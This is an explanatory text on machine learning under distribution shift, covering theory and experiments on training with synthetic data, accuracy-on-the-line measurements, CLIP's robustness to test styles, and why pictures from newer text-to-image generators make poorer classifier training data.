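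The hidden constant includes √C because the proof multiplies the quantity inside the square root by the largest density ratio. With no approximation floor, matching the guarantee for a C of 1 takes 100 times as many examples when C is 10. This is an upper bound, so real training may need far fewer. The theorem also covers some unbounded density ratios if very high values are rare enough, but at a slower rate. If the ratio only has a finite average square under Q, halving the bound takes 256 times as many examples.

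Odunlami and colleagues tested the case where the synthetic data covers the real data, using points in a plane. The synthetic points filled a disk, and the real points filled a ring inside it. They trained small networks on each kind of data, with 100 random seeds, and tested them all on real points. Errors fell at comparable rates. With small training sets, the networks trained on synthetic points varied much more from run to run, because a small sample from the disk may leave parts of the ring nearly empty. The researchers therefore recommend using far more synthetic examples than one would use if training on real data.

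It is hard to check whether real projects meet the coverage condition. Some image generators, such as generative adversarial networks, turn a short list of random numbers into a picture. Their outputs probably lie on a low-dimensional surface within the space of possible pictures, and real pictures may lie off it. Diffusion models may give some probability to every picture, but that alone does not keep the density ratio small.

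### Failure outside the covered region

Theorem 4 concerns real inputs in regions where Q has no probability. Suppose the class of networks is flexible enough to include one that is nearly optimal on synthetic data and gives the less likely label to nearly every uncovered real input. That network's synthetic error can be within any chosen margin ε of the best possible, while its error on the uncovered part of P is within ε of the worst possible. Corollary 5 extends this to the case where Q covers none of P:

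error under P ≥ 1 − (lowest possible error under P) − ε

If perfect classification is possible, the real error can therefore be arbitrarily close to 100%. More synthetic data cannot rule out this network, because it differs from an ideal classifier only on inputs that never occur in synthetic data.

The result holds even when the two distributions are very close in Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example with odd and even multiples of 0.001, every synthetic input is 0.001 away from a real one, so the Wasserstein distance is tiny although the two sets never overlap. A flexible network's output can still change between neighbouring points.

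Theorem 7 restores a guarantee by limiting how quickly answers can change. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. The theorem assumes such a limit for the network's log-odds, f(x), and for the true log-odds of the label, f*(x). Positive log-odds mean label 1 and negative log-odds mean label 0. Around a synthetic input where the network gives the correct label, neither function can change sign within the radius

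r(x) = min( |f(x)| / L_f , |f*(x)| / L* )

Suppose that at some synthetic input the network's log-odds are 3 and change by at most 10 per unit of distance, while the true log-odds are 2 and change by at most 4. The network's log-odds then stay positive within a distance of 3/10 = 0.3, and the true log-odds within 2/4 = 0.5, so the network must give the correct label to every input in a ball of radius 0.3. The network's excess error on real data is at most the probability that a real input falls outside all such balls around synthetic inputs. If the balls include every real input, the network does as well as the best possible classifier, even if no real input could appear in the synthetic data.

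This guarantee is difficult to use because the developer does not know the true log-odds or how quickly they change. Both functions also approach zero near the boundary between labels, so the balls are smallest where mistakes are most likely. Odunlami and colleagues derive another bound under similar conditions by adding a multiple of the Wasserstein distance inside the square root of Theorem 3. A small Wasserstein distance is then informative, because the network's output can no longer change abruptly. However, a stricter limit on the network raises the approximation floor, since the network may be unable to fit the true labelling rule.

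### Worst cases and ordinary training

To see how often lack of coverage causes failure, Odunlami and colleagues started with identical synthetic and real distributions and gradually moved the synthetic one away. When they moved it across the boundary between the labels, one class disappeared from the training set and the error on real data rose steeply to chance level. At a shift of about 0.225, the best runs still matched the best possible error while the worst did no better than chance. When they moved it along the boundary instead, both classes stayed in the training set. The median error stayed well below chance even when the synthetic and real regions no longer overlapped, though runs still varied widely.

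They also tested pictures from current image generators. They used a vision-language model to caption 10,400 real ImageNet pictures of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear. Three generators, FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image, each made a picture from every caption. A fourth, HunyuanImage 3.0, made only 1,000 because of the compute it requires, bringing the total to 32,200 synthetic pictures. Using captions of the real pictures keeps the content of the two sets similar, so the remaining differences come mostly from the generators.

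A network trained to distinguish real pictures from generated ones was almost perfectly accurate. If the full distributions could be separated perfectly, Q would cover none of P, so this result suggests that coverage is largely missing. It is weaker evidence that the generated animals lack anything a classifier needs, because a faint pattern in every generated picture would be enough to separate the two groups, even if it had nothing to do with cats or bears.

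The researchers then deliberately built a bad classifier by training it on generated pictures with correct labels and real pictures with inverted ones. Its error was as low as 0.5% on synthetic pictures and reached 99.25% on real ones. A developer who chose models by their synthetic scores would have no reason to reject it. If Q covered P, the two sets of labels would conflict as the training set grew, and no classifier could satisfy both. The experiment shows that such a network exists, but gives no evidence that ordinary training would find one, because this classifier learned its errors from the inverted labels on real pictures. Odunlami and colleagues say such models would almost certainly never arise in normal training.

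Ordinary training gave much better results. The team trained 90 architectures from 14 families on synthetic pictures alone. For each generator, networks with lower synthetic error tended to have lower real error, similar to the "accuracy on the line" pattern that other researchers have found under natural shifts. The squared correlation, r², was as high as 0.92 for Qwen-Image, so a straight line accounted for 92% of the variation in real error between architectures. Synthetic test scores can therefore help a developer choose between networks, but synthetic and real error can differ greatly even when they are strongly correlated. The architectures also ranged from simple to modern, and a wide range of ability makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

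The theorems do not explain why ordinary networks do so much better than the worst case. Odunlami and colleagues attribute this gap to inductive bias, because the synthetic data alone cannot determine whether training produces a good network or the deliberately bad one. Which biases are responsible is still unknown.

### The best mix of synthetic and real data

Developers who have some labelled real data can train on both real and synthetic data. Ben-David and colleagues analysed this approach in 2010, weighting the error on target data by α and the error on source data by 1 − α. Relying on source data can add a bias of up to (1 − α)(½ d(Q, P) + λ), while relying on a small target sample adds noise. The best α depends on how much the domains differ and the size of each sample. In experiments on sentiment classification, intermediate weights did better than training on either domain alone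 or weighting every example equally.

Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Data*, developed a theory of the best ratio of synthetic to real data. They began with kernel regression, which predicts a value for a new input from its similarity to training inputs. Let N be the number of real examples, M the number of synthetic ones and ρ the ratio M/N. D measures the discrepancy between the true function and the synthetic generator, and σ² is the noise in the real labels. The error bound has the form

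error ≲ (D + σ²) / (N ρ²) + D · ρᵏ

where k is close to 2 for smooth problems. The first term falls as the share of synthetic data rises, because synthetic data makes the fitted function less sensitive to noise in a small real sample. The second term rises because the fit also moves towards the generator's mistakes. Their sum is U-shaped, with a minimum at the best ratio. The best M grows roughly as N to the power of ¾, so with 16 times as much real data, a developer should use about 8 times as much synthetic data, and the best ratio halves. A more accurate generator or noisier real labels raise the best ratio.

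A second theorem extends the U shape to other models, using the Wasserstein distance between real and synthetic data. It is consistent with Corollary 5, which allows total failure at tiny Wasserstein distances, because Shidani and colleagues assume every candidate model is Lipschitz. This excludes the abrupt changes that the failure requires. Their training loss also includes real data, while Odunlami and colleagues train on synthetic data alone. The theorem also requires a small enough Wasserstein distance, a large enough real sample, and at least one candidate model with very low error on real data.

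Both of Shidani and colleagues' results assume unlimited synthetic data, which removes its sampling noise. They made this assumption after the usual analysis gave a loose bound, under which the best amount of synthetic data was always either none or unlimited. The U shape therefore comes partly from a formulation chosen to match earlier experiments, and it needs testing on new data.

The researchers tested it on brain scans from people with multiple sclerosis. They trained a network to outline lesions using 100 real scans and between 0.25 and 8 times as much synthetic data. Its validation loss fell and then rose as the synthetic share increased, whereas adding more real scans kept lowering it. This U-shaped curve became sharper when the researchers made the synthetic scans noisier. However, they had trained the generator on the remaining scans from the same source, which is part of a collection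 of more than 200,000. The synthetic scans therefore carried information from many real scans that the network was not trained on, and a hospital with only 100 scans in total could not build the same generator.

The formula is also hard to use to choose the ratio in advance. When the researchers measured the variance on the original pixel scale, it predicted a best ratio of 1.958 for the scans, close to the observed 2. After they normalised the data, a routine step in training, the prediction fell to 0.12. As a rule of thumb, Shidani and colleagues suggest using one to two times as much synthetic data as real data, and more only if the generator is exceptionally accurate.

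This advice is compatible with Odunlami and colleagues' recommendation to use very large synthetic sets, because the number of synthetic examples and their total weight in the loss are separate choices. Shidani and colleagues' theory concerns the weight, which sets the ratio of synthetic to real examples only if every example counts equally. A developer can generate many more pictures and reduce the weight of each one so that their total weight stays the same. The larger set lowers the sampling noise without giving the generator's errors more influence on training.

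## How is performance under shift measured?

Researchers measure performance under shift by comparing a model's accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution Q with its accuracy on data from a target distribution P. The conclusions they can draw depend on how they obtain the data from P.

### Four test designs

The mildest shifts come from collecting a test set a second time. ImageNet-V2 repeats the procedure behind ImageNet's test set with new photographs, and CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 do the same for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. This design shows how much a score depends on the details of one collection, but not which details matter. To find out why scores are lower on the new CIFAR-10 sets, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested networks trained on ImageNet on CIFAR-10 pictures. The networks had no further training,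 so they could not have adapted to the original CIFAR-10 collection. The gap between old and new sets shrank but did not disappear. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from training on the original data. The rest seems to arise because the new pictures are harder for networks, although people do about equally well on both sets.

Controlled corruptions change one thing at a time. CIFAR-10-C applies 19 artificial corruptions, such as fog, snow and random noise, to the CIFAR-10 test images. The objects and labels stay the same, so any change in accuracy must come from the corruption. But robustness to these corruptions may not carry over to natural shifts. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) notes that methods that excel on artificial shifts still lose substantial accuracy on WILDS, a benchmark of ten real-world datasets.

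Researchers have the most control when they invent the whole task. Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026), in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, generate control problems in which a state is a list of numbers between 0 and 1. A fixed rule gives the best action for every state, including states outside that range, so researchers can move an agent step by step away from its training region and measure exactly how far its actions are from the best ones. The problems are not designed to resemble practical tasks, so the results may not apply to such tasks.

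The benchmarks WILDS and DomainBed hold out whole domains from training. In the Camelyon17 task from WILDS, networks detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital that contributed no training data. In iWildCam, also from WILDS, they identify animals in photographs from new camera traps. These shifts are realistic, but hospitals differ in staining, equipment and patients at once, so a drop in accuracy alone does not show which difference caused it. The results also depend on how researchers tune and choose their models. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, which combines seven datasets, and tested every method under the same conditions. Ordinary training, which just minimises average loss, matched the best specialised methods when implemented carefully.

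Training on synthetic data and testing on real data changes the training set instead of the test set, so the most useful comparison is with the same network trained on real data. Suppose a network trained on rendered pictures scores 95% on rendered pictures and 70% on photographs. If an identical network trained on photographs scores 72% on the same photographs, training on synthetic data lowered accuracy by only 2 points, and the photographs are harder than the rendered pictures. If the second network scores 94%, training on synthetic data lowered accuracy by 24 points. This comparison measures the total loss in accuracy but doesn't show how much of it comes from poor textures, missing content or wrong labels.

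### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues trained or collected more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy under P against its accuracy under Q. For many shifts the points lay close to a straight line, usually well below the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal. Training longer, adding data from Q and changing settings moved models along the same line.

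The fit is closest after a probit transform, which converts each accuracy into the corresponding number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The table gives R², the share of variation the line accounts for after the transform.

| Training data | Shifted test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 |
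| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | Later years, worst-performing region | 0.984 |
| Rendered household objects | New lighting and textures | 0.975 |
| iWildCam, pretrained networks | New camera traps | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | New camera traps | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | Equal random noise in every direction | 0.44 |

The pattern was weakest on Camelyon17. Among models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals, accuracy on the new hospital ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation.

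Miller and colleagues give a simple theory of why a line might appear. Suppose two labels are equally common, and the inputs with each label form a round Gaussian cloud. For a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the midpoint between the clouds, probit accuracy is the distance from either cloud's centre to the boundary, in standard deviations. A shift that multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the width of the clouds by γ therefore multiplies every such classifier's probit accuracy by α/γ, so the classifiers all fall on one line. Also moving the centres in a random direction has little effect when there are many dimensions, because a random direction is almost parallel to the boundary.

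The same theory may explain why random noise breaks the pattern. Images vary a lot in some directions and little in others, and equal noise in all directions does the most harm to classifiers that rely on low-variance directions, so two classifiers with the same accuracy under Q can differ in accuracy under P. When Miller and colleagues instead added noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

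### Effective robustness

Effective robustness is a model's OOD accuracy minus the accuracy that the line predicts for it. Suppose that for some shift the line is

probit(OOD accuracy) = 0.9 × probit(in-distribution accuracy) − 0.4

For a model with 80% in-distribution accuracy, the probit is 0.84. The line gives 0.9 × 0.84 − 0.4 ≈ 0.36, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of about 64%. If the model scores 70% under the shift, it has about 6 points of effective robustness. A second model that scores 90% in distribution and 77% under the shift would be the better choice for most users, but its effective robustness would be zero because the line predicts 77%.

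The measure depends on which models define the line, and these are normally trained only on data from Q. Pretraining on other data does not always move a model off the line. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned gained accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 but stayed on the line. The same was true for satellite images. But on iWildCam, pretrained networks followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with new camera positions but not with satellite images, which are taken from overhead.

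### Estimating accuracy without labels

Measuring effective robustness requires labelled data from P, which may be expensive. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that unlabelled data can sometimes be enough. They measured agreement, the fraction of inputs on which two networks give the same answer, for many pairs of networks. When accuracy under Q and P lay on a line (an R² of at least 0.95), agreement did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. For satellite images, the slopes were 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement. On Camelyon17 both relationships were weak, with R² values of 0.26 and 0.23.

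A developer can run several networks on unlabelled data from P and check whether their agreement follows a line. If it does, the developer can use that line to convert a network's known accuracy under Q into an estimate of its accuracy under P. On shifts where agreement followed a line, Baek and colleagues' estimates had a mean error of at most 2 percentage points.

Baek and colleagues found matching lines only for neural networks, not for the other kinds of classifier they tried. The slopes also differed somewhat on CIFAR-10.2, at 0.77 and 0.84. More fundamentally, unlabelled data cannot rule out the failures that Ben-David and colleagues constructed, in which the same inputs could have opposite labels. Networks that all rely on one shortcut could keep agreeing after it stops working.

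Agreement can still help rank models. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), the rank correlation between agreement and true accuracy was 0.926 on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and 0.979 on a set of cell images. The networks' confidence was badly calibrated on both sets, although earlier theory had required good calibration.

### When higher accuracy predicts worse transfer

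The line can also slope downwards. Sanyal and colleagues found this in their satellite experiments, in networks that had fitted every wrong label, and again with coloured handwritten digits. The task was to tell digits below 5 from the rest, and each digit's colour partly predicted its label. The researchers flipped some training labels at random, trained networks until they fitted every training label, and then tested them on clean labels with a weaker link between colour and label. Networks with higher in-distribution accuracy did better under the shift when few labels had been flipped, but worse when many had.

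Their theorem for linear classifiers explains how this can happen. It assumes that the shift changes only nuisance features, which have no bearing on the correct label, and on average pushes them against the classifier's weights. The shift then makes the classifier reject an input that it had correctly labelled positive with a probability of at least

1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

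Here k is the number of nuisance features the classifier uses, which increases as it fits more wrong labels, and τ and M are the smallest and largest sizes of those features' weights. γ is the strength of the push, σ is its random spread, and C is the highest score the classifier gives any input before the shift. The bound applies when C is less than kτγ. If τ, M and σ are all 1, γ is 0.5 and C is 20, the bound guarantees an error of at least 22% with 50 nuisance features and 99% with 100.

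An average can also hide a reversal. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. They used one set of models to choose the examples and another to check the result. For chest X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital system, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86 on the full test set but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total. Models that improved overall did worse on patients with certain conditions, including disease of the lining around the lungs.

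The search is designed to find negative correlations, so finding some is unsurprising. However, randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified examples showed almost no correlation. The size of the hidden subsets varied greatly. In PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6% of the test images. The researchers checked their subsets on new models rather than new images, so the results are stronger evidence about these test sets than about future patients.

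*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that benchmarks with a strong positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy are unsuitable for testing reliance on shortcuts, because their shifts do not make harmful shortcuts fail. To find out whether a model uses a shortcut, a developer needs a test in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

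### Does robustness on one test predict robustness on another?

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* with two families of openly released language models, OPT and OLMo 2. The models had to judge how two sentences are logically related, for example whether the first implies the second. The researchers fine-tuned each model on up to 128 examples from one dataset and tested it on seven others at several points during training.

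At each point in a model's training run, they predicted the score on every shifted test from the in-distribution score and recorded the difference between the actual and predicted scores. This difference is a kind of effective robustness, measured within one run. They then tested whether a model that did better than expected on one test also did better than expected on another. For some pairs of tests, these differences had a strong positive correlation in one model and a negative one in another, with no consistent pattern by model size or training set.

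The largest OPT model, trained on the SNLI dataset, had a raw score of 86.0% on a similar dataset but 49.7% (chance was 50%) on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share many words. Whether this model appears to generalise therefore depends on which test the researcher chooses.

The evidence covers one type of task and models with at most 32 billion weights, and each result comes from only three training runs. Boglioni and colleagues also could not determine whether the models had seen the test sets during pretraining. Their results are still a good reason to use several shifted tests, especially since the pattern was not stable even within one family of models.

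### Does CLIP generalise, or has it seen the test styles before?

CLIP is an image classifier from OpenAI, trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. It labels a picture by choosing the closest of several written descriptions. It has unusually high effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketches of ImageNet objects. These tests were out of distribution for networks trained on ImageNet, but a web collection as large as CLIP's contains many sketches and paintings.

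Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures. LAION contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. A version of CLIP trained on LAION was also more accurate on sketches that resembled its training data, correctly classifying 35% of those with no close match and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

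The researchers then filtered about 200 million LAION pictures, with ImageNet's training pictures added. For every test sketch, they removed all pictures more similar to it than its closest match in ImageNet. This removed 8.3 million pictures. When they trained CLIP from scratch on the rest, its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. The line for networks trained on ImageNet predicted about 14%, so about 31 points of effective robustness remained. Close matches to the test pictures could therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

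Much the same team later challenged this conclusion. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, pointed out that the filter removed close matches but left other pictures in the same styles. At least 6.4% of the data that remained after filtering for all the tests consisted of sketches, paintings and other renditions. The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand, trained a classifier to separate natural pictures from renditions, and built a training set of 57 million natural pictures. They also removed misplaced pictures from the test sets. Accuracy on the cleaned tests was:

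| Training set of 57 million pictures | Natural pictures | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural pictures and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing some natural pictures with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions but barely changed accuracy on natural pictures. The random sample alone would be weaker evidence, because it also contains many ambiguous pictures that the natural set excludes.

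The two experiments are compatible. CLIP can do well without a close match to each test picture in its training data, but much of its success on renditions depends on having renditions in that data. Training on renditions does not explain all of its robustness. On unusual natural photographs, such as those in ObjectNet, the network trained only on natural pictures had about the same effective robustness as one trained on ordinary LAION data. Similar photographs in the training set may explain that result too, since the researchers separated only natural pictures from renditions.

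Roughly a million of the 57 million pictures in the natural set may not have been natural, because the classifier had a precision of 98% on validation data. The experiment was also smaller than CLIP's original training. However, the relative loss on renditions was stable between 4 million and 57 million pictures, which makes it less likely that scale alone would remove it.

### A checklist for transfer claims

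These questions apply to any claim that training on one kind of data improves performance on another:

- What in the training data resembles the test? Removing exact copies is not enough, as the CLIP experiments show. Pretraining counts as well, and *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) warns that pretrained weights can leak information about a supposedly unseen domain.
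- Did the test influence the training data? Looking at benchmark questions while designing a generator counts as influence. An unseen benchmark is a public test that contributed no tasks to the training data and played no part in its design.
- Did the untrained baseline get a suitable prompt, and could the scoring program read its answers? *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) lists prompting, answer extraction and scoring among the sources of error in cybersecurity benchmarks. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026), malformed output accounted for 30% of a small Llama model's failures and under 1% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. Training that only taught the small model the required format could look like a gain in ability.
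- How many training runs does the result include, and how much do they differ? Boglioni and colleagues report an accuracy of 81.8 ± 24.8% for one OLMo 2 model over three runs, so a single run could have suggested almost anything. Repeating a test on the same trained model does not measure this variation. Nor does it show the effect of rewording the prompt, which was much larger than rerun noise in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*.
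- Who or what chose the final model? If a developer trains on synthetic data but picks the best version using labelled real examples, the result depends on real data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard a method as incomplete unless it includes a rule for making this choice.

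## Can image classifiers learn from generated pictures?

Image classifiers can learn to recognise real objects from pictures made by text-to-image models, which generate images from written prompts. Classifiers trained this way usually do much worse than those trained on the same number of photographs, and the methods that narrow this gap the most use photographs at some other stage.

### Early results and the retrieval test

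Researchers can generate an almost unlimited number of labelled pictures with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model released openly in 2022, because the class name in the prompt also serves as the label. Over the next two years, several teams trained networks on generated pictures alone. One of these networks, SynCLR, outperformed a version of CLIP trained on two billion pictures from the LAION collection (LAION-2B). This was surprising because Stable Diffusion had been trained on the same collection, and its output can't contain more information about those pictures than the pictures themselves.

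Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, pointed out that this comparison changed two things. SynCLR's pictures were synthetic, but its designers had also tailored them to the test tasks, while LAION-2B is a general collection. To separate the two effects, they searched LAION-2B for real pictures that suited each task, for example by looking for class names in the captions. They then fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP model on either the retrieved pictures or Stable Diffusion's output.

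Retrieved pictures helped much more than generated ones in recognising aircraft models. A linear classifier using CLIP's features scored 64.9% before fine-tuning, 68.7% after fine-tuning on 139,000 generated pictures and 82.7% after fine-tuning on the same number of retrieved ones. It took 500,000 generated pictures to match the accuracy reached with 15,000 retrieved ones. Across five tasks, generated pictures never beat retrieved ones, and on ImageNet they sometimes lowered accuracy.

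Many of the generated aircraft had the wrong details. A real Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but the generated ones often did not. Generated pictures also contain artefacts such as blurred edges. To measure the effect of artefacts separately, the researchers added noise to retrieved pictures and had Stable Diffusion remove it, which left its artefacts on real content. Even slight processing lowered accuracy on aircraft. But heavily processed pictures still trained better classifiers than fully generated ones, so errors in content must also matter.

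Retrieval requires access to the generator's training data. At the time of the study, Stable Diffusion was the only modern text-to-image model whose training data was public.

### Newer generators, worse training data

*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) found that pictures generated from class names have become worse training data since 2022, even though generators have improved greatly. The researchers tested thirteen text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. Each model generated 100,000 pictures, 500 for each of 200 ImageNet classes. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on each set and tested it on real ImageNet photographs. They used only generated pictures to choose the final version of each network.

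They also trained networks to draw boxes around objects (detection) and to outline them pixel by pixel (segmentation). Average precision (AP) measures how well a detector finds objects and places its boxes. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) measures how much the predicted outlines overlap the labelled ones. Higher scores are better for both.

| Training pictures | Year | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on the generator's own pictures | Detection AP | Segmentation mIoU |
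|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | – | 73.0% | – | 20.2 | 75.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% | 11.9 | 49.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% | 11.0 | 40.2 |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% | 6.5 | 27.9 |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% | 6.1 | 26.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% | 3.1 | 12.6 |

The drop occurred even though the detection and segmentation networks started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The same program, SAM 3, produced the boxes and outlines for both real and generated pictures, so a difference in labelling method can't explain the gap.

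The decline was large but uneven. Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, both from 2023, gave an accuracy of 30.5%, lower than the figure for Stable Diffusion 3.0 a year later. Three of the thirteen generators were fast versions that draw a picture in four steps, and each gave worse results than the slower model it came from. SDXL Turbo, for example, reached only 10.3%. The downward trend is still clear without the fast versions. Adamkiewicz and colleagues used the same guidance setting, which controls how closely a picture follows its prompt, for all the generators, and it may have suited some better than others.

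*Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a smaller decline. It compared four versions of Stable Diffusion on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Networks trained on 130,000 pictures from version 1.5 reached 59.2% accuracy, compared with 55.9% for version 2.1 and 52.8% for SDXL.

Newer generators follow prompts better, but better prompt-following did not lead to better training data. Generators that scored higher on GenEval, which tests whether a picture contains the requested objects, colours, numbers and positions, tended to produce worse training data from class names. This may be because a prompt such as "goldfish" leaves almost everything about the picture open, and a newer generator fills in the rest in much the same way each time.

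### Density and coverage

Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested for this lack of variety with two measures, density and coverage. Both begin by turning every picture into a list of numbers, here using CLIP, so that similar pictures lie close together. Each real picture has a neighbourhood that extends to its k-th nearest real neighbour. With M generated pictures,

density = (1 / kM) × (for each generated picture, the number of real neighbourhoods it falls in, summed over all M)

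coverage = the share of real neighbourhoods that contain at least one generated picture

Suppose there are 100 photographs of goldfish and k is 5. A generator draws every goldfish in a glass bowl, and each picture falls in the neighbourhoods of the same 10 photographs. Density is 10/5 = 2, twice the value expected from a perfect copy of the real distribution. Coverage is only 10%, because no generated picture resembles the photographs of ponds, shop tanks or fish held in a hand.

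Generators with lower density and higher coverage tended to give better classifiers. Many of the generators that gave poor classifiers had high density, which suggests that their pictures clustered in a small part of the real distribution. SDXL, Sana and Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored low on both measures, which suggests that their pictures mostly fell outside the real distribution. SDXL, for instance, tends to produce pictures that resemble artwork when the prompt doesn't specify a style. Newer generators often placed the object in the centre against a plain or blurred background.

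This lack of variety also helps to explain why classifiers trained on photographs recognised generated pictures fairly well, while classifiers trained on generated pictures did badly on photographs. A network that has seen many kinds of goldfish can easily recognise a centred goldfish in a bowl. A network trained only on such pictures doesn't learn which features stay the same when the fish is partly hidden or in a murky pond.

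The classifiers had learned their training data well. The network trained on Qwen-Image scored 97.9% on new pictures from that generator, so poor training can't explain its 9.9% on photographs. Odunlami and colleagues found a correlation between synthetic and real accuracy among networks trained on the same generator's pictures, but these results limit its use for choosing between generators. A developer who chose by synthetic test scores would have picked SDXL Turbo, which had the highest score on its own pictures (99.2%) and nearly the lowest on photographs.

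### Texture and fine detail

To find out what was wrong with the generated pictures, Adamkiewicz and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and repeated the comparison with real training data. To test structure, they converted every picture into a depth map, which records the distance to each point and removes colour and texture. To test texture, they used a network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The gap between real and generated training data was consistently much narrower for structure than for texture.

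The depth maps come from another neural network, which may smooth over some mistakes in the generated shapes. But a separate test with filtered pictures gave a similar result. High spatial frequencies carry fine detail such as fur and sharp edges, while low frequencies carry gradual changes in brightness and colour. The gap was larger when the classifiers saw only the high frequencies.

Image compression causes some of the loss of detail. These generators produce a compressed picture, which a decoder then expands to full size. The researchers used components from three generators to compress and expand real ImageNet photographs, trained classifiers on the results and tested them on unaltered photographs. Accuracy fell from 73.0% to between 69.7% and 70.6% on ordinary pictures, and from 51.6% to about 37% on pictures with only high frequencies.

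Compression is therefore a major cause of the loss of fine detail, but it explains little of the overall gap. Stable Diffusion 1.5's compression component caused a drop of 2.5 points, while training on that model's generated pictures caused a drop of 27.5. Compression also can't explain why newer generators did worse, because Flux's component preserved about as much as Stable Diffusion 1.5's. Errors in fine detail may also explain how Odunlami and colleagues' network separated real pictures from generated ones.

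### What detailed captions add

Detailed prompts make generated pictures more varied. Adamkiewicz and colleagues had the language model GPT-4.1 nano write two or three sentences about each real training picture, covering its background, visible objects and camera angle. They added the class name to each description and used it as a prompt. Coverage rose, density fell, and the resulting classifiers did better on photographs. The generators that had done badly with class names alone improved most. Qwen-Image, which had been the worst with class names alone, was among those that did well with the detailed prompts.

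Captions improved structure and low-frequency content much more than texture or fine detail. Accuracy also depended on having many different captions. When the researchers used only 100 captions per class and generated five pictures from each, the generators that relied most on captions gained less from larger training sets.

A language model wrote these captions from 100,000 real photographs that people had already collected and labelled, and training directly on those photographs gives 73.0%. Unlike the class names, the captions also give the generator information about which settings, poses and camera angles are common in ImageNet. Adamkiewicz and colleagues call this a best case and say it is impractical for building a fully synthetic dataset.

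Prompts written without real photographs can achieve part of the gain from using captions of real photographs. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues, 2024) compared networks that were each trained on 16 million generated pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet was 51% when the prompts were class names, 55% when they used 80 standard phrases such as "high-quality photo of" a given class, and 60% when they were captions that a model wrote for real photographs.

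### Generating the examples a classifier finds hard

Askari-Hemmat and colleagues developed Deliberate Practice, a method that chooses new pictures according to what the classifier has not yet learned. The classifier first trains on an initial set of generated pictures until its accuracy on real validation photographs stops improving. The generator then makes pictures that the classifier is uncertain about, these are added to the training set, and training resumes. This cycle repeats many times.

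The method measures uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

where p(y) is the probability that the classifier assigns to class y. With two classes, entropy is 0.69 if the classifier gives each a probability of 50%, and 0.06 if it gives one of them 99%. At each step of the diffusion process, the method estimates the finished picture, calculates the classifier's entropy on it and adjusts the picture to raise that entropy. The generator itself does not change. Early in training, this produced school buses in unusual colours. Later it produced buses with odd shapes or from odd angles.

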